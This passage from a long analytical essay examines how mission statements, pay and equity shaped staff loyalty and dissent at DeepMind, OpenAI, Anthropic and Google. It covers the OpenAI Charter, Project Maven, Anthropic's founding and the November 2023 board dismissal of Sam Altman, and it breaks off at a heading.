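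A mission may thus have little effect on most people and a large effect on a minority. Employers can find that minority by offering lower pay for the mission job. It also follows that a lab can't count on its mission to motivate staff who joined mainly for other reasons.

Staff may also care about what their leaders believe. *What drives motivated agents* reports an experiment designed to separate two possible reasons for effort, working for the right cause and working for someone who shares it. Participants cared mostly about whether the person they worked for shared their mission. If researchers at AI labs are similar, they will work harder for a chief executive who seems to share their mission than for one who adopts the same policies for commercial reasons. Leaders then have an incentive to appear sincere, and staff who trust them may be slower to notice when policy changes. But evidence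 that a leader never believed in the mission could be very damaging, even if the lab's policies had been good.

### Pay, applicants and misconduct

If people value a mission, they should accept lower pay to work for it. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, tested a milder version of this idea, in which the employer gave to charity but the work had no social purpose. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for very small tasks, 434 workers stated the lowest payment they would accept for a one-minute job. Those who had read about the employer's charitable giving asked for an average of 14.0 cents, and those who had not asked for 15.8 cents. The difference was only marginally significant, so it could plausibly be due to chance.

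The effect was much clearer among workers with perfect approval ratings. Without the message, they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and the message cut that premium by about 6 cents. In a second experiment on Elance, a marketplace for larger freelance jobs, applicants who learned about the employer's social responsibility bid 44 percent less. This would be good news for a lab that hopes to attract exceptional people with its mission, although earning a perfect rating on simple online tasks is very different from doing exceptional research.

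Burbano's survey evidence suggests that workers responded to the message partly because they took it as a sign that the employer was trustworthy and would treat them fairly, which even a completely selfish worker would value. A safety promise could attract people to an AI lab for the same reason. Breaking it might then make staff worry about how the lab will treat them, as well as the public. This could be one reason complaints about ideals and complaints about pay went together at the Chinese hospital.

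Scientists also accept lower pay for reasons unrelated to a mission. Burbano cites research showing that employers can pay scientists less if they let them pursue science at work, and that better-qualified scientists will give up more pay for the chance to publish. Someone who turned down a higher offer to join a lab may have wanted its research freedom, and may be angrier about new restrictions on publishing than about a rushed release.

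Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, started a data-entry firm to find out how a social purpose affects recruitment. They advertised in 12 American cities and emailed details of the job to more than 1,100 people who replied. The emails offered either $11 or $15 an hour, chosen at random, and some included four sentences explaining that the firm charged charitable clients only what the work cost. Those sentences increased applications by about a quarter, while the higher wage increased them by about a third.

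The people they hired worked from home, recording details such as potholes and broken windows in photographs of streets. On alternate days, a message told them that the day's client was a nonprofit. Everyone saw these messages, whichever email they had received, so the researchers could separate how the purpose affected who was attracted to the job from how it affected people already doing it. The emails about charitable clients attracted faster and more accurate workers, and the daily messages made people work faster and waste less time.

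The researchers estimated that hiring with the charitable message cut the cost of each unit of output by roughly 25 percent. By their calculation, a firm with more than 411 such workers could spend $1 million a year on social responsibility and save more than it spent. An employer can therefore profit from advertising a good cause without caring about it, so if a lab recruits on its mission, that is weak evidence that its leaders believe in the mission.

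Appeals to a good cause can also make people behave worse. List and Momeni (2017), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, studied cheating by employees. According to Hedblom and colleagues' summary, social responsibility led some of them to misbehave at work. One possible reason is moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done something good allow themselves to do something bad. This differs from lying to protect an employer, because the employee may be cheating the employer too. For example, an engineer who feels virtuous for working at a safety-focused lab might be more willing to skip a tedious security check.

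### Highly paid researchers with equity

None of these experiments resembles a career at an AI lab. The work lasted between a minute and ten days, and the participants earned very little. The missions also stayed the same, so nobody had to decide whether to keep working for an employer that had abandoned its cause. Even the data-entry workers, whose clients changed from day to day, had no reason to feel that anyone had broken a promise.

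Besley and Ghatak's basic case assumes that the worker has no attractive alternative, which is plainly false for a sought-after researcher. They also consider the case where outside offers determine pay. With a fixed wage of zero and an outside offer worth u to the worker, the bonus becomes √(2u) − θ. In the illustrative example, suppose u is 0.245. Both a believer and a nonbeliever put in 0.7 of effort, but the believer accepts a bonus of 0.3 while the nonbeliever needs 0.7. The employer earns 0.35 from the believer and 0.07 from the nonbeliever, so belief is worth 0.28 to the employer, more than before.

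The wage discount depends on the outside offer having no mission of its own. A bank or an advertising company would have to compensate a believer for giving up the cause, but another lab with a similar mission would not. Researchers who care about safe AI could therefore still command very high pay when labs compete for them, as they did in 2025. A similar rival also makes it easier for staff to hold a lab to its word, because they can leave for the rival without giving up the money or the cause if their own lab drifts from its mission. The threat of leaving would work even if disappointed researchers never reduced their effort.

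Equity makes it harder to use the model to predict loyalty. In the model, the bonus and the mission benefit depend on the same success. But shares pay off when the company becomes more valuable, which might result from a release that a safety researcher considers reckless. Suppose abandoning the mission eliminates the worker's θ of 0.4 but raises their financial stake in success from 0.2 to 0.6. The total is still 0.6, so the worker puts in the same effort and is just as well off. The company doesn't have to deceive its staff about breaking its promise, because they share in the proceeds.

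High pay may also gradually change who works at a lab. Jeworrek and Mertins (2019) cite an experiment by Banuri and Keefer in which high pay attracted people who were less motivated to help others. If later hires join for the money alone, the share of staff who believe in the mission could fall even if no early employees left, and the staff would have less reason to object if the mission changed.

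Large fortunes also cast doubt on the model's explanation of why believers take mission jobs. Besley and Ghatak argue that earning money elsewhere and donating it is likely to be an imperfect substitute for working on a cause, partly because people value being personally involved. This is persuasive for a teacher or a nurse, whose donations would be small, but a researcher with $40 million in shares could fund an entire safety organization. If that researcher thought the lab had betrayed its mission, they might reasonably stay until the shares vested and then give the money away. That could do more for AI safety than resigning in protest, but until then the lab would keep a skilled researcher and have one less critic.

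## The promises made by the labs and Google, 2010–2018

When DeepMind and OpenAI hired their first researchers, the founders relied more on a sense of purpose, because nobody could then have promised $40 million in shares. How much that purpose could later help an unhappy employee depended on exactly what the founders had promised and whether employees could read those promises.

### DeepMind and the terms of its sale

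Demis Hassabis and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010 to solve intelligence and then, as quoted in The Times Magazine, "to use that to solve everything else". This aim contains no promise about safety or who should benefit, so a researcher who thought the company was being reckless would have found little in it to quote.

The restrictions came four years later, with the sale to Google. Google paid more than $600 million, according to 9to5Google, and Fortune reported that Hassabis chose Google even though Facebook (now Meta) had offered more. As soon as news of the sale broke, Efrati (2014) reported in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* that the deal included an ethics board.

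The agreement also barred military use. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner, who resigned from the lab in 2026, quotes Hassabis as saying that under this term no DeepMind technology "will be used for military or intelligence purposes". When an interviewer put a similar description to Hassabis in Time's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, he did not dispute it.

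Hassabis describes the ban as broad and without exceptions. But Google and DeepMind never published the agreement, so employees have had to rely on other people's accounts of it. Employees also weren't parties to the agreement, and normally only the parties can enforce a contract or agree to change it. The founders were the obvious people to enforce this one, but they worked for Google after the sale.

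The ethics board was even harder to appeal to. The Guardian asked several times and reported that DeepMind consistently refused to disclose who sat on it or what it discussed. The newspaper got one on-the-record answer, in January 2016, when Hassabis said that DeepMind had convened the board and that its discussions were confidential because the board was internal. Employees can't hold anyone to decisions they haven't seen, though a board that meets in private may still restrain a company.

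Hassabis later told a biographer, whom Turner quotes, that he had originally wanted a "trustless" way to ensure safety, one that would not depend on anyone's goodwill. He decided instead to focus on building trust with Google, so that he would be part of the discussion when a safety question came up. DeepMind also tried and failed to win more independence from Google. Its staff were left depending on Hassabis to remember what he had negotiated and to insist on it.

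### What OpenAI told its first recruits

On December 11, 2015, OpenAI announced itself as a nonprofit that would try to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). It said it would build value for everyone rather than for shareholders, strongly encourage its researchers to publish, and share any patents with the world. The founders hoped this was "what matters most to the best in the field", which shows that they were writing for top researchers.

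Three days before OpenAI's launch, Elon Musk, who was then co-chair with Sam Altman, told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent, according to emails that came out in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. In their drafts, they admitted that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". In the published version, the founders described the work as difficult and did not mention pay.

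On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers". He asked Musk whether he could raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000. Altman thought the mission motivated them all but that a raise would be a good signal. Two months later, Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that the founding team had initially accepted offers of $175,000 each and that OpenAI added $100,000 the day after the launch. In return, it asked each of them to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers and trust OpenAI to take care of them.

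Some of them did give up a lot of money. One had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI lab. But the promise OpenAI asked for was loyalty to an employer. People who had just joined to help humanity might not have noticed the difference, since the two hardly conflicted at that point.

To limit conflicts of interest, Altman suggested in June 2015 giving researchers stock in Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, so that their financial gains would be "uncorrelated to what they build". A researcher paid this way could oppose a release without making their own shares less valuable, whereas most lab employees today hold stock in their employer and could lose money by doing so.

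The mission didn't outweigh pay for everyone. Another candidate worried about taking a large pay cut, and in January 2018 Brockman admitted that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only" over pay.

### Openness as a recruiting strategy

Three weeks after the launch, OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk and Altman about an article on the danger of open-sourcing AI, namely that an unscrupulous group with enough computing power could use published research to build an unsafe system. Sutskever accepted that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He explained that "Open" meant everyone should benefit from the technology once it existed, and said it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in parentheses that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied, "Yup".

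OpenAI (2024) released this email to show that Musk had never thought the mission required giving everything away. But the main text of its post ended the quotation just before the remark about recruitment. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded that openness had been mostly a recruiting tactic.

That conclusion goes a little too far. Sutskever had reason to take the article's safety objection seriously, and the founders did not treat the limits of openness as a secret. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a fact-checker at *Wired* which acknowledged that OpenAI might later hold back dangerous technology. But the announcement that recruits had read in December contained no such warning. Scientists often accept lower pay for the freedom to publish, so some recruits had probably accepted less pay in return for a practice that their leaders already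 expected to end.

In the announcement, OpenAI also reported that its funders had committed $1 billion, but by its own account in 2024 the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The wording has since changed too. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the press release on the day it came out, including the hope that AI would be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The copy now on OpenAI's website has only "as possible".

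By 2017 the founders were discussing whether to give up the purely nonprofit form, because they realized they would need billions of dollars a year. The negotiations with Musk collapsed that September. Shivon Zilis, who worked with both Musk and OpenAI, then told Musk that almost all the staff had heard the for-profit structure was not happening. OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary about 18 months later.

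In November 2015 Altman told Musk that OpenAI's bylaws would require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might endanger humanity, and that researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. That reference might have given employees something closer to legal standing. The founders left the idea out of the public announcement.

Staff had some informal influence while OpenAI was small enough for a chief executive to consult everyone. It had about 55 people in mid-2017. In January 2018 OpenAI was considering an initial coin offering, which would have raised money by selling a cryptocurrency. Altman found that members of the safety team had many concerns and told Musk that he would consult everyone, because it was "really important we get buy-in". OpenAI had dropped the plan by March, but Musk had also refused to support it, so it is hard to know how much the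 safety team's objections mattered.

### The Charter, clause by clause

Brockman told Musk that same January that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground". In April OpenAI published its Charter, which set out the principles it would follow in pursuing its mission. People inside the company had commented on the text, which gives staff a better claim to it than if executives had written it without them. But OpenAI set up no procedure for employees who thought the company was violating the Charter, and named no one to settle disagreements about what it meant.

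In the first principle, on who benefits, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests before one's own, and courts enforce it in relationships such as that between a trustee and a beneficiary. Humanity can't go to court, so in practice this clause gives an employee moral standing to object on everyone's behalf. An employee who opposed a deal with a domineering investor could also cite the promises to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power" and to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders. A leader who wanted the deal could argue that the investor's power was not undue, and that OpenAI had warned in the same section that it would need "substantial resources".

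In its Charter's best-known promise, made under the heading of long-term safety, OpenAI said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. An employee who thought a rival met this description could demand that OpenAI keep its word. The employee could also argue that OpenAI did not have to build AGI first, since it said in the Charter's opening that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe and beneficial AGI.

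However, a leader could contest every condition by arguing that the rival was not value-aligned or that its technology was less advanced than it seemed, and OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements. The clause also applies only when another project is about to build AGI first, so OpenAI would never have to stop competing as long as it stayed ahead. Nor does it cover careless rivals, the case in which a race would be easiest to justify.

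Until someone invoked it, the promise required nothing of OpenAI and was good for its reputation. OpenAI cited the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as one of the ways it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. The principles it published in April 2026 no longer include the promise, according to Euronews (2026).

The Charter's third principle, technical leadership, helps leaders most. OpenAI wrote that to be effective in addressing AGI's impact on society, it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. This is the only sentence in the Charter with the word "must". It can justify almost anything that improves OpenAI's models, such as a larger data center, or that brings in the money for one. A dissenter could reply that being on the cutting edge is only a means, and that OpenAI can hardly reduce AGI's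 dangers by adding to them. The dissenter could also note that OpenAI promised to strive to lead only in areas "directly aligned with our mission and expertise", which might exclude a product built purely for revenue.

Staff and leaders can both quote the Charter, but leaders have more opportunities to do so. They can cite the need to stay at the cutting edge in every budget and product launch, whereas the promise to stop competing and assist another project applies only in a situation that might never arise, and that people would probably disagree about if it did.

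In the final principle, on cooperation, OpenAI said publicly what Sutskever had already written in private, that it expected to publish less of its research in future because of safety and security concerns. At the time it was publishing most of it. Researchers who joined after April 2018 therefore had warning that they might not be able to publish, unlike those who had joined because of the 2015 announcement.

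### Project Maven

Google employees tested a much vaguer promise before anyone had tried to use the Charter against OpenAI. In March 2018, Gizmodo revealed that Google was helping the US Defense Department analyze drone footage with AI under a program called Project Maven. Employees wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the project and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". IT-Online's *Google workers protest Pentagon deal* (2018) reprints the letter.

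The signers believed that Google's values required it to stay out of "the business of war". They had no specific promise about military work to cite, so they relied partly on the company's old motto. Futurism quoted their argument that Google's history, its reach into billions of lives and "its motto Don't Be Evil" set it apart from other companies. They also appealed to Google's interests, warning that the work would "irreparably damage" the company's image (Washington Times, 2018). This fits Packer's theory that people who identify strongly with a group dissent when they think it is harming itself.

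Google's managers did not reject the motto. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, had assured employees that the technology would not "operate or fly drones", as BGR reported, and would not launch weapons. The signers objected that once the military had the technology, it could use it to help with those tasks. "Don't Be Evil" was too general to settle that dispute, because Greene could accept it completely and still say that Maven was not evil.

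The employees were acting against their leaders, but most of them took little risk. More than 3,100 people had signed by early April, and Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter* puts the eventual number at nearly 4,000. That was less than 6 percent of the workforce at Google's parent, Alphabet, which had about 70,000 employees according to Pulse Nigeria's *Thousands of Google employees asked CEO Sundar Pichai to stop providing AI*. Dozens of the signers were senior engineers, and the company had encouraged employees to speak out since its early days, according to a *New York Times* report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. The people who resigned in protest that spring, about a dozen by a Gizmodo count cited in Software Ethics Casebook, gave up more. Google had still not agreed to the letter's demands when Gray (2018) reported the resignations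 in mid-May in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*.

In June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. A few days later, Google published its AI Principles. Both were real changes, but smaller than the ones employees had asked for. Google let the contract run out instead of cancelling it, and it did not give up all warfare technology. According to Turner's summary, it ruled out AI for weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people, and for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. A tool that finds vehicles in drone footage arguably falls outside both bans, so Google might have been able to take on Maven again without breaking its new rules.

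Google also had reasons to retreat that had little to do with its motto. The contract was small beside its other business, and every week of the dispute brought more bad press. AI engineers were scarce, and the signers warned that Maven would hurt Google's ability to compete for them. Employees' equity is a less likely explanation for the protest itself, because one contract could barely affect the price of Alphabet stock. Maven is thus good evidence that staff can use a vague public value to change a company's decision when the company has little to lose, but much weaker evidence about what happens when it would have to give up something it badly wants.

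Still, the motto proved more useful to Google's employees than a secret contract term would have been, because everyone could quote it. The AI Principles then gave them more precise wording to quote, until Google removed their ban on weapons in 2025, as Axios reported in *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025).

In 2018, DeepMind also publicly pledged not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis and Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, signed the pledge in their own names. Google could rewrite its principles at any time, but doing so would not release them from that promise.

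## Investors arrive and some staff leave, 2019–2022

OpenAI had said in its Charter that it would need substantial resources, and eleven months later it changed its legal form to raise them. DeepMind already had a rich owner, and its founders were trying to make the lab more independent of it. People who had joined either lab for its mission had to judge whether the new arrangements fit that mission. At OpenAI, some of them eventually left and founded Anthropic.

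### The capped-profit company

On March 11, 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that most of its staff now worked for a new partnership, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees would share in the profits up to a limit agreed in advance, and everything above it would go to the original nonprofit. For the first investors, the limit was 100 times their investment. TechCrunch calculated that someone who invested $10 million could collect $1 billion before reaching the cap. The nonprofit would get nothing from that stake unless it earned more than $1 billion. Vice mocked the caps as "extremely modest".

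OpenAI expected to set lower profit caps as it made progress. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, it negotiated the later caps with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was in "single digits now". The reorganization of October 2025 removed the caps after about six and a half years.

The new structure also let OpenAI offer recruits "startup-like equity", which tied their wealth to what they built. In 2015 Altman had suggested avoiding this by paying researchers in another firm's stock. OpenAI tried to deal with the conflict of interest by having every investor and employee sign an agreement that the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. It put this condition in large purple boxes at the start of the paperwork.

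Those boxes mainly protected OpenAI, though they look like the firmest promise it had yet made to its staff. An employee who signed could hardly complain if the company put the Charter ahead of profits, but OpenAI mentioned no right to complain if it did the reverse. That was a matter for the nonprofit's board, three of whose eight members were OpenAI executives. Only board members without a financial stake could vote when investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

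### Microsoft's billion

Four months later, Microsoft invested $1 billion. Fortune (2019) explained that OpenAI had been at a disadvantage against corporate labs whose owners ran their own cloud computing businesses, and that Musk, its biggest early donor, had cut back his commitment in 2018.

In March 2019 OpenAI said it was focusing "exclusively" on new technology rather than commercial products, and hoped to work out how to earn a return only once it had created safe AGI. In July it announced that it would license some of its technology before then, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. By June 2020 it was selling access to its language model GPT-3. An employee who called this a betrayal would have had a weak case on the wording, because OpenAI had described the March plan only as what it believed "today".

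Few employees reacted in public. Outsiders had been noisier in March, when OpenAI announced the capped-profit company. In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (2020), the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan recalled that he wrote a blog post about it the next day but held it back for over a year, partly because "lots of people were yelling". The best-documented objection from inside came from Dario Amodei, then one of OpenAI's research leaders. According to Tech Brew's summary of a magazine investigation, Amodei demanded that the Microsoft deal protect the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and assist it. OpenAI had repeated that promise in March and added that it would merge with such a rival even if investors got nothing, so anyone about to invest a billion dollars would have had good reason to object to it.

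### The Charter and the pay review

In February 2020 the journalist Karen Hao published a report on OpenAI in *MIT Technology Review*, based on three days at its office and nearly three dozen interviews. The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) noted Hao's account that Brockman recited the Charter "like scripture" and that employees' pay depended on how well they adhered to it. Hao reported that junior staff had to understand and internalize the Charter, more experienced staff had to keep their team's projects consistent with it, and the most senior had to uphold it, improve it and hold others accountable for doing the same.

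That made objecting part of a senior employee's job, which few companies do. Someone in that position who thought the Microsoft deal broke the Charter could argue that keeping quiet would be poor performance.

But somebody has to decide what adherence means. In an interview for Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*, Hao recalled a joke that every OpenAI employee would define AGI differently, and argued that such a vague mission was open to "ideological interpretation". Suppose an engineer thinks selling GPT-3 violates the Charter, while the engineer's manager thinks it funds the Charter's goals. Both may be sincere, but only the manager writes the engineer's performance review. The engineer also needs good reviews to reach the level at which holding others accountable becomes a duty.

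Rewarding staff for believing in the Charter also makes it harder to tell who actually believes in it. If questioning the company's direction can look like doubting the Charter, ambitious staff will keep their doubts private, and leaders will overestimate their support. *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*, a forum discussion, quotes a passage saying that many of Hao's interviewees insisted on anonymity because they lacked permission to speak or "feared retaliation". So the pay rule probably helped the people who interpreted the Charter more than it helped the Charter itself. A reviewer from outside management might have changed that.

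In the same discussion, one participant cited the AI researcher Rao Kambhampati's view that Hao's article had the tone of a hit piece "without an actual hit". Others thought some of its criticisms were fair, and one called the intense emotional investment it described a red flag for burnout. It is unclear how strictly OpenAI applied the pay rule.

### The departures that produced Anthropic

In December 2020 OpenAI announced that Amodei, by then its vice president of research, was leaving with a handful of colleagues. OpenAI said it supported the move and that, according to the group, their new project would probably involve less product development and more research. Those who left over the next few months included people who had built GPT-3 and people who had run OpenAI's safety and policy work.

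Amodei has since explained the split in several ways. In a 2023 interview, he said the group had believed that models would keep improving as developers gave them more computing power, and that the models needed work on safety as well as scale. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that they had not left over the Microsoft deal, and that he had been involved in commercializing GPT-3. He said the issue was how a company went about such things, and that it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision when you could pursue your own with people you trusted. By 2025 he was saying that a company's leaders had to be honest and sincere, because otherwise even good safety work would only help a bad project.

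Tech Brew quotes a blunter line from Amodei's private notes: "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." That makes distrust of Altman a more convincing explanation than a simple quarrel between research and products, especially as Anthropic went on to sell products too. The notes are evidence of what Amodei thought, but they don't establish that he was right about Altman. His public account also suits him as head of a rival that recruits from the same small pool of people.

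Psychologists studying broken ideological promises expected disappointed believers to stay and try harder. Amodei apparently did so at first, bargaining over the Microsoft deal, but left about eighteen months later.

### How Anthropic hired

The founders made Anthropic a public benefit corporation and recruited people who worried about what advanced AI might do. On its application form, Anthropic asks candidates why they want to work there and warns them that it takes the answer seriously. The question probably keeps out people with no interest in safety, but a good writer can answer it convincingly without being sincere, as with the later question about worthless stock.

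In early job advertisements, Anthropic offered to match employees' gifts of equity three to one, on up to half of their grant. Someone with $10 million in shares who gave away half would direct $20 million to charity, $5 million of it their own. Because such a gift costs the employee money, it is better evidence of conviction than an essay. The match also gives a generous employee more reason to protect the share price. If the price halved, the charities would lose $10 million and the donor $2.5 million, whereas a colleague with the same shareholding who had pledged nothing would lose $5 million. Anthropic later offered new recruits a smaller match.

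The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the most original part of the design, hold no equity in Anthropic, which is meant to leave them free to choose directors who will put safety ahead of profit. But Anthropic created the trust's special shares only in 2023, and the trustees' power to choose directors was to grow in stages. Someone who joined in 2021 or 2022 had to rely on a corporate form that employees can't enforce and on the word of founders who had left OpenAI because they didn't trust its leader.

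The staff who left OpenAI to found Anthropic still needed investors. In April 2022 Anthropic raised $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed that November.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders wanted to solve the problem of trust by changing who controlled the lab. They negotiated with Google for years, and one of their ideas was the kind of legal structure that nonprofits use. They reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as the systems they hoped to build, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder, pushed hardest of DeepMind's leaders for an ethics and safety board, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's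 history of the lab.

In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort was over. An ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and how Google used it. The Verge identified the board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council and quoted a DeepMind spokesperson, who replied that the lab had "both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support".

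The founders had thought operational autonomy insufficient, because an owner who grants it can take it back. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain two years later. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of DeepMind's chief executive, and nobody replaced him. A Google spokesperson described his new role as an expanded one in science and long-term strategy. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that the rest of Google was gradually absorbing the lab. One called Hassabis's change of role a "small step" that continued the trend.

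Staff could do very little in 2021. The talks had been private, and the outcome was settled by the time of the call. The terms of the 2014 sale were still secret, and DeepMind relied on Google's money. Staff did not mount a public campaign like the one against Project Maven, in part because it is much easier to organize against a specific contract than in support of a corporate structure that never existed.

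People at DeepMind could have left together, as the Anthropic group had just done, but the law made that harder in London than in California. California voids most agreements that stop employees from joining or starting a competitor, whereas English courts will enforce reasonable ones. Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind was using such agreements to stop some departing staff from working for competitors for up to a year.

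### The two disputes compared

The Anthropic group thought the mission required leaders they could trust, while DeepMind's founders thought it required a structure that would make such trust unnecessary. The Anthropic group acted against its chief executive, but at DeepMind the chief executive, Hassabis, was the one asking for change. Employees who shared his worry had reason to leave the matter to him because he knew more and had better access to Google, and this may have kept them quiet.

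Anthropic's founders also gave up more than DeepMind's leaders and staff, who kept their jobs and their Alphabet stock. The founders left senior jobs and any unvested OpenAI equity for a company that might have failed. They have since become extremely rich, but nobody could have counted on that in 2021.

Neither dispute changed the company as the objectors wanted. OpenAI went on selling GPT-3, and Google kept control of DeepMind. Motives other than the mission could also explain both disputes. Founding a company appeals to ambitious people who disagree with their boss, and it gave Amodei the final say he had lacked at OpenAI. DeepMind's founders would also have gained power from independence, and Google had a commercial reason to refuse because it was paying for the research.

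### Did leaving serve the mission or add a racer?

Anthropic's founders argued that a safety-focused lab had to be at the frontier to have any influence. OpenAI had started from a similar idea. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). OpenAI's founders distrusted Google and started a competitor, and five years later some of their own staff distrusted OpenAI and did the same. Each decision can be defended individually, but anyone who distrusts the current leaders can use the same argument, and each time someone acts on it, another lab joins the race.

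The best evidence that Anthropic behaved differently comes from 2022. By its own account, it had a first version of its chatbot, Claude, that spring and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. According to the LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, it did so rather hastily because of a false rumor that Anthropic was about to release its own chatbot. A few months later, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". Mallaby concludes that "the incentives for gradualism crumbled" once consumers had embraced ChatGPT.

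Anthropic held back, but its existence may still have hastened the release of ChatGPT, which set off the race. A lab's restraint does little to reassure rivals who can't see it or don't believe it will last. OpenAI might have rushed anyway for fear of Google, and someone would probably have released a popular chatbot before long. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, dates the race to develop and monetize AI from ChatGPT's debut, and notes that Anthropic was soon raising sums comparable to the further $10 billion Microsoft put into OpenAI.

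The departures also removed several senior people from OpenAI who had strict views on safety and might have argued against a hurried release. But those who stayed gained a similar lab to leave for, which made a threat to resign more believable. For the period up to 2022, the argument that leaving added another competitor to the race is the stronger one, because the benefits claimed for Anthropic lay mostly in the future, while the pressure on OpenAI was immediate. The result is also awkward for OpenAI's Charter, which promised to assist a safety-conscious rival if it came close to AGI first. When OpenAI heard that such a rival was about to release a chatbot, it hurried to release one first.

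## OpenAI's staff and the dismissal of Sam Altman, November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, using the strongest power it had to protect the mission. Four days later it agreed to take him back, after nearly every employee had threatened to leave. The directors and the employees both said they were acting for the mission.

### The dismissal

The board had six members, including Altman and Greg Brockman, its chairman. The four who removed Altman were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. In announcing the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. It said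 the board's fundamental responsibility was to advance the mission and preserve the Charter's principles, and noted that the independent directors held no equity. But it gave no example of anything Altman had concealed.

The directors had examples from Sutskever, who had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it in a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a record of his sworn testimony in October 2025, most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. The staff did not know about the memo, Murati's contribution to it, or Sutskever's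 earlier deliberations.

The board made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. He was supposed to stay at the company but resigned within hours. He ended his farewell post, reproduced in Giles's *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out* (2023), by saying that he still believed in the mission. Three more people left the same day, including the research director, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

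### The weekend

On Saturday night most of OpenAI's employees, including Murati, posted messages of support for Altman, in what SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team* called "the night of a hundred hearts". At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, McCauley testified that she and other directors had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). If those reports were right, Altman and Brockman were giving employees an explanation while the board was still declining to give one.

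The executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever, who was there, recalled that she put it even more bluntly.

That weekend the directors also held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge in Altman's place. Sutskever was very unhappy with the idea, but he remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once. A merger had some basis in OpenAI's principles, because its Charter promised to assist a safety-conscious rival. But many of OpenAI's staff would have had to work for people who had left the company three years earlier.

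On Sunday, after two days of negotiation, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft, and the company promised jobs to any OpenAI employees who wanted to follow them. Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce invited OpenAI employees to send him their CVs. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) described Nadella and Benioff as leading a "feeding frenzy".

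### The letter

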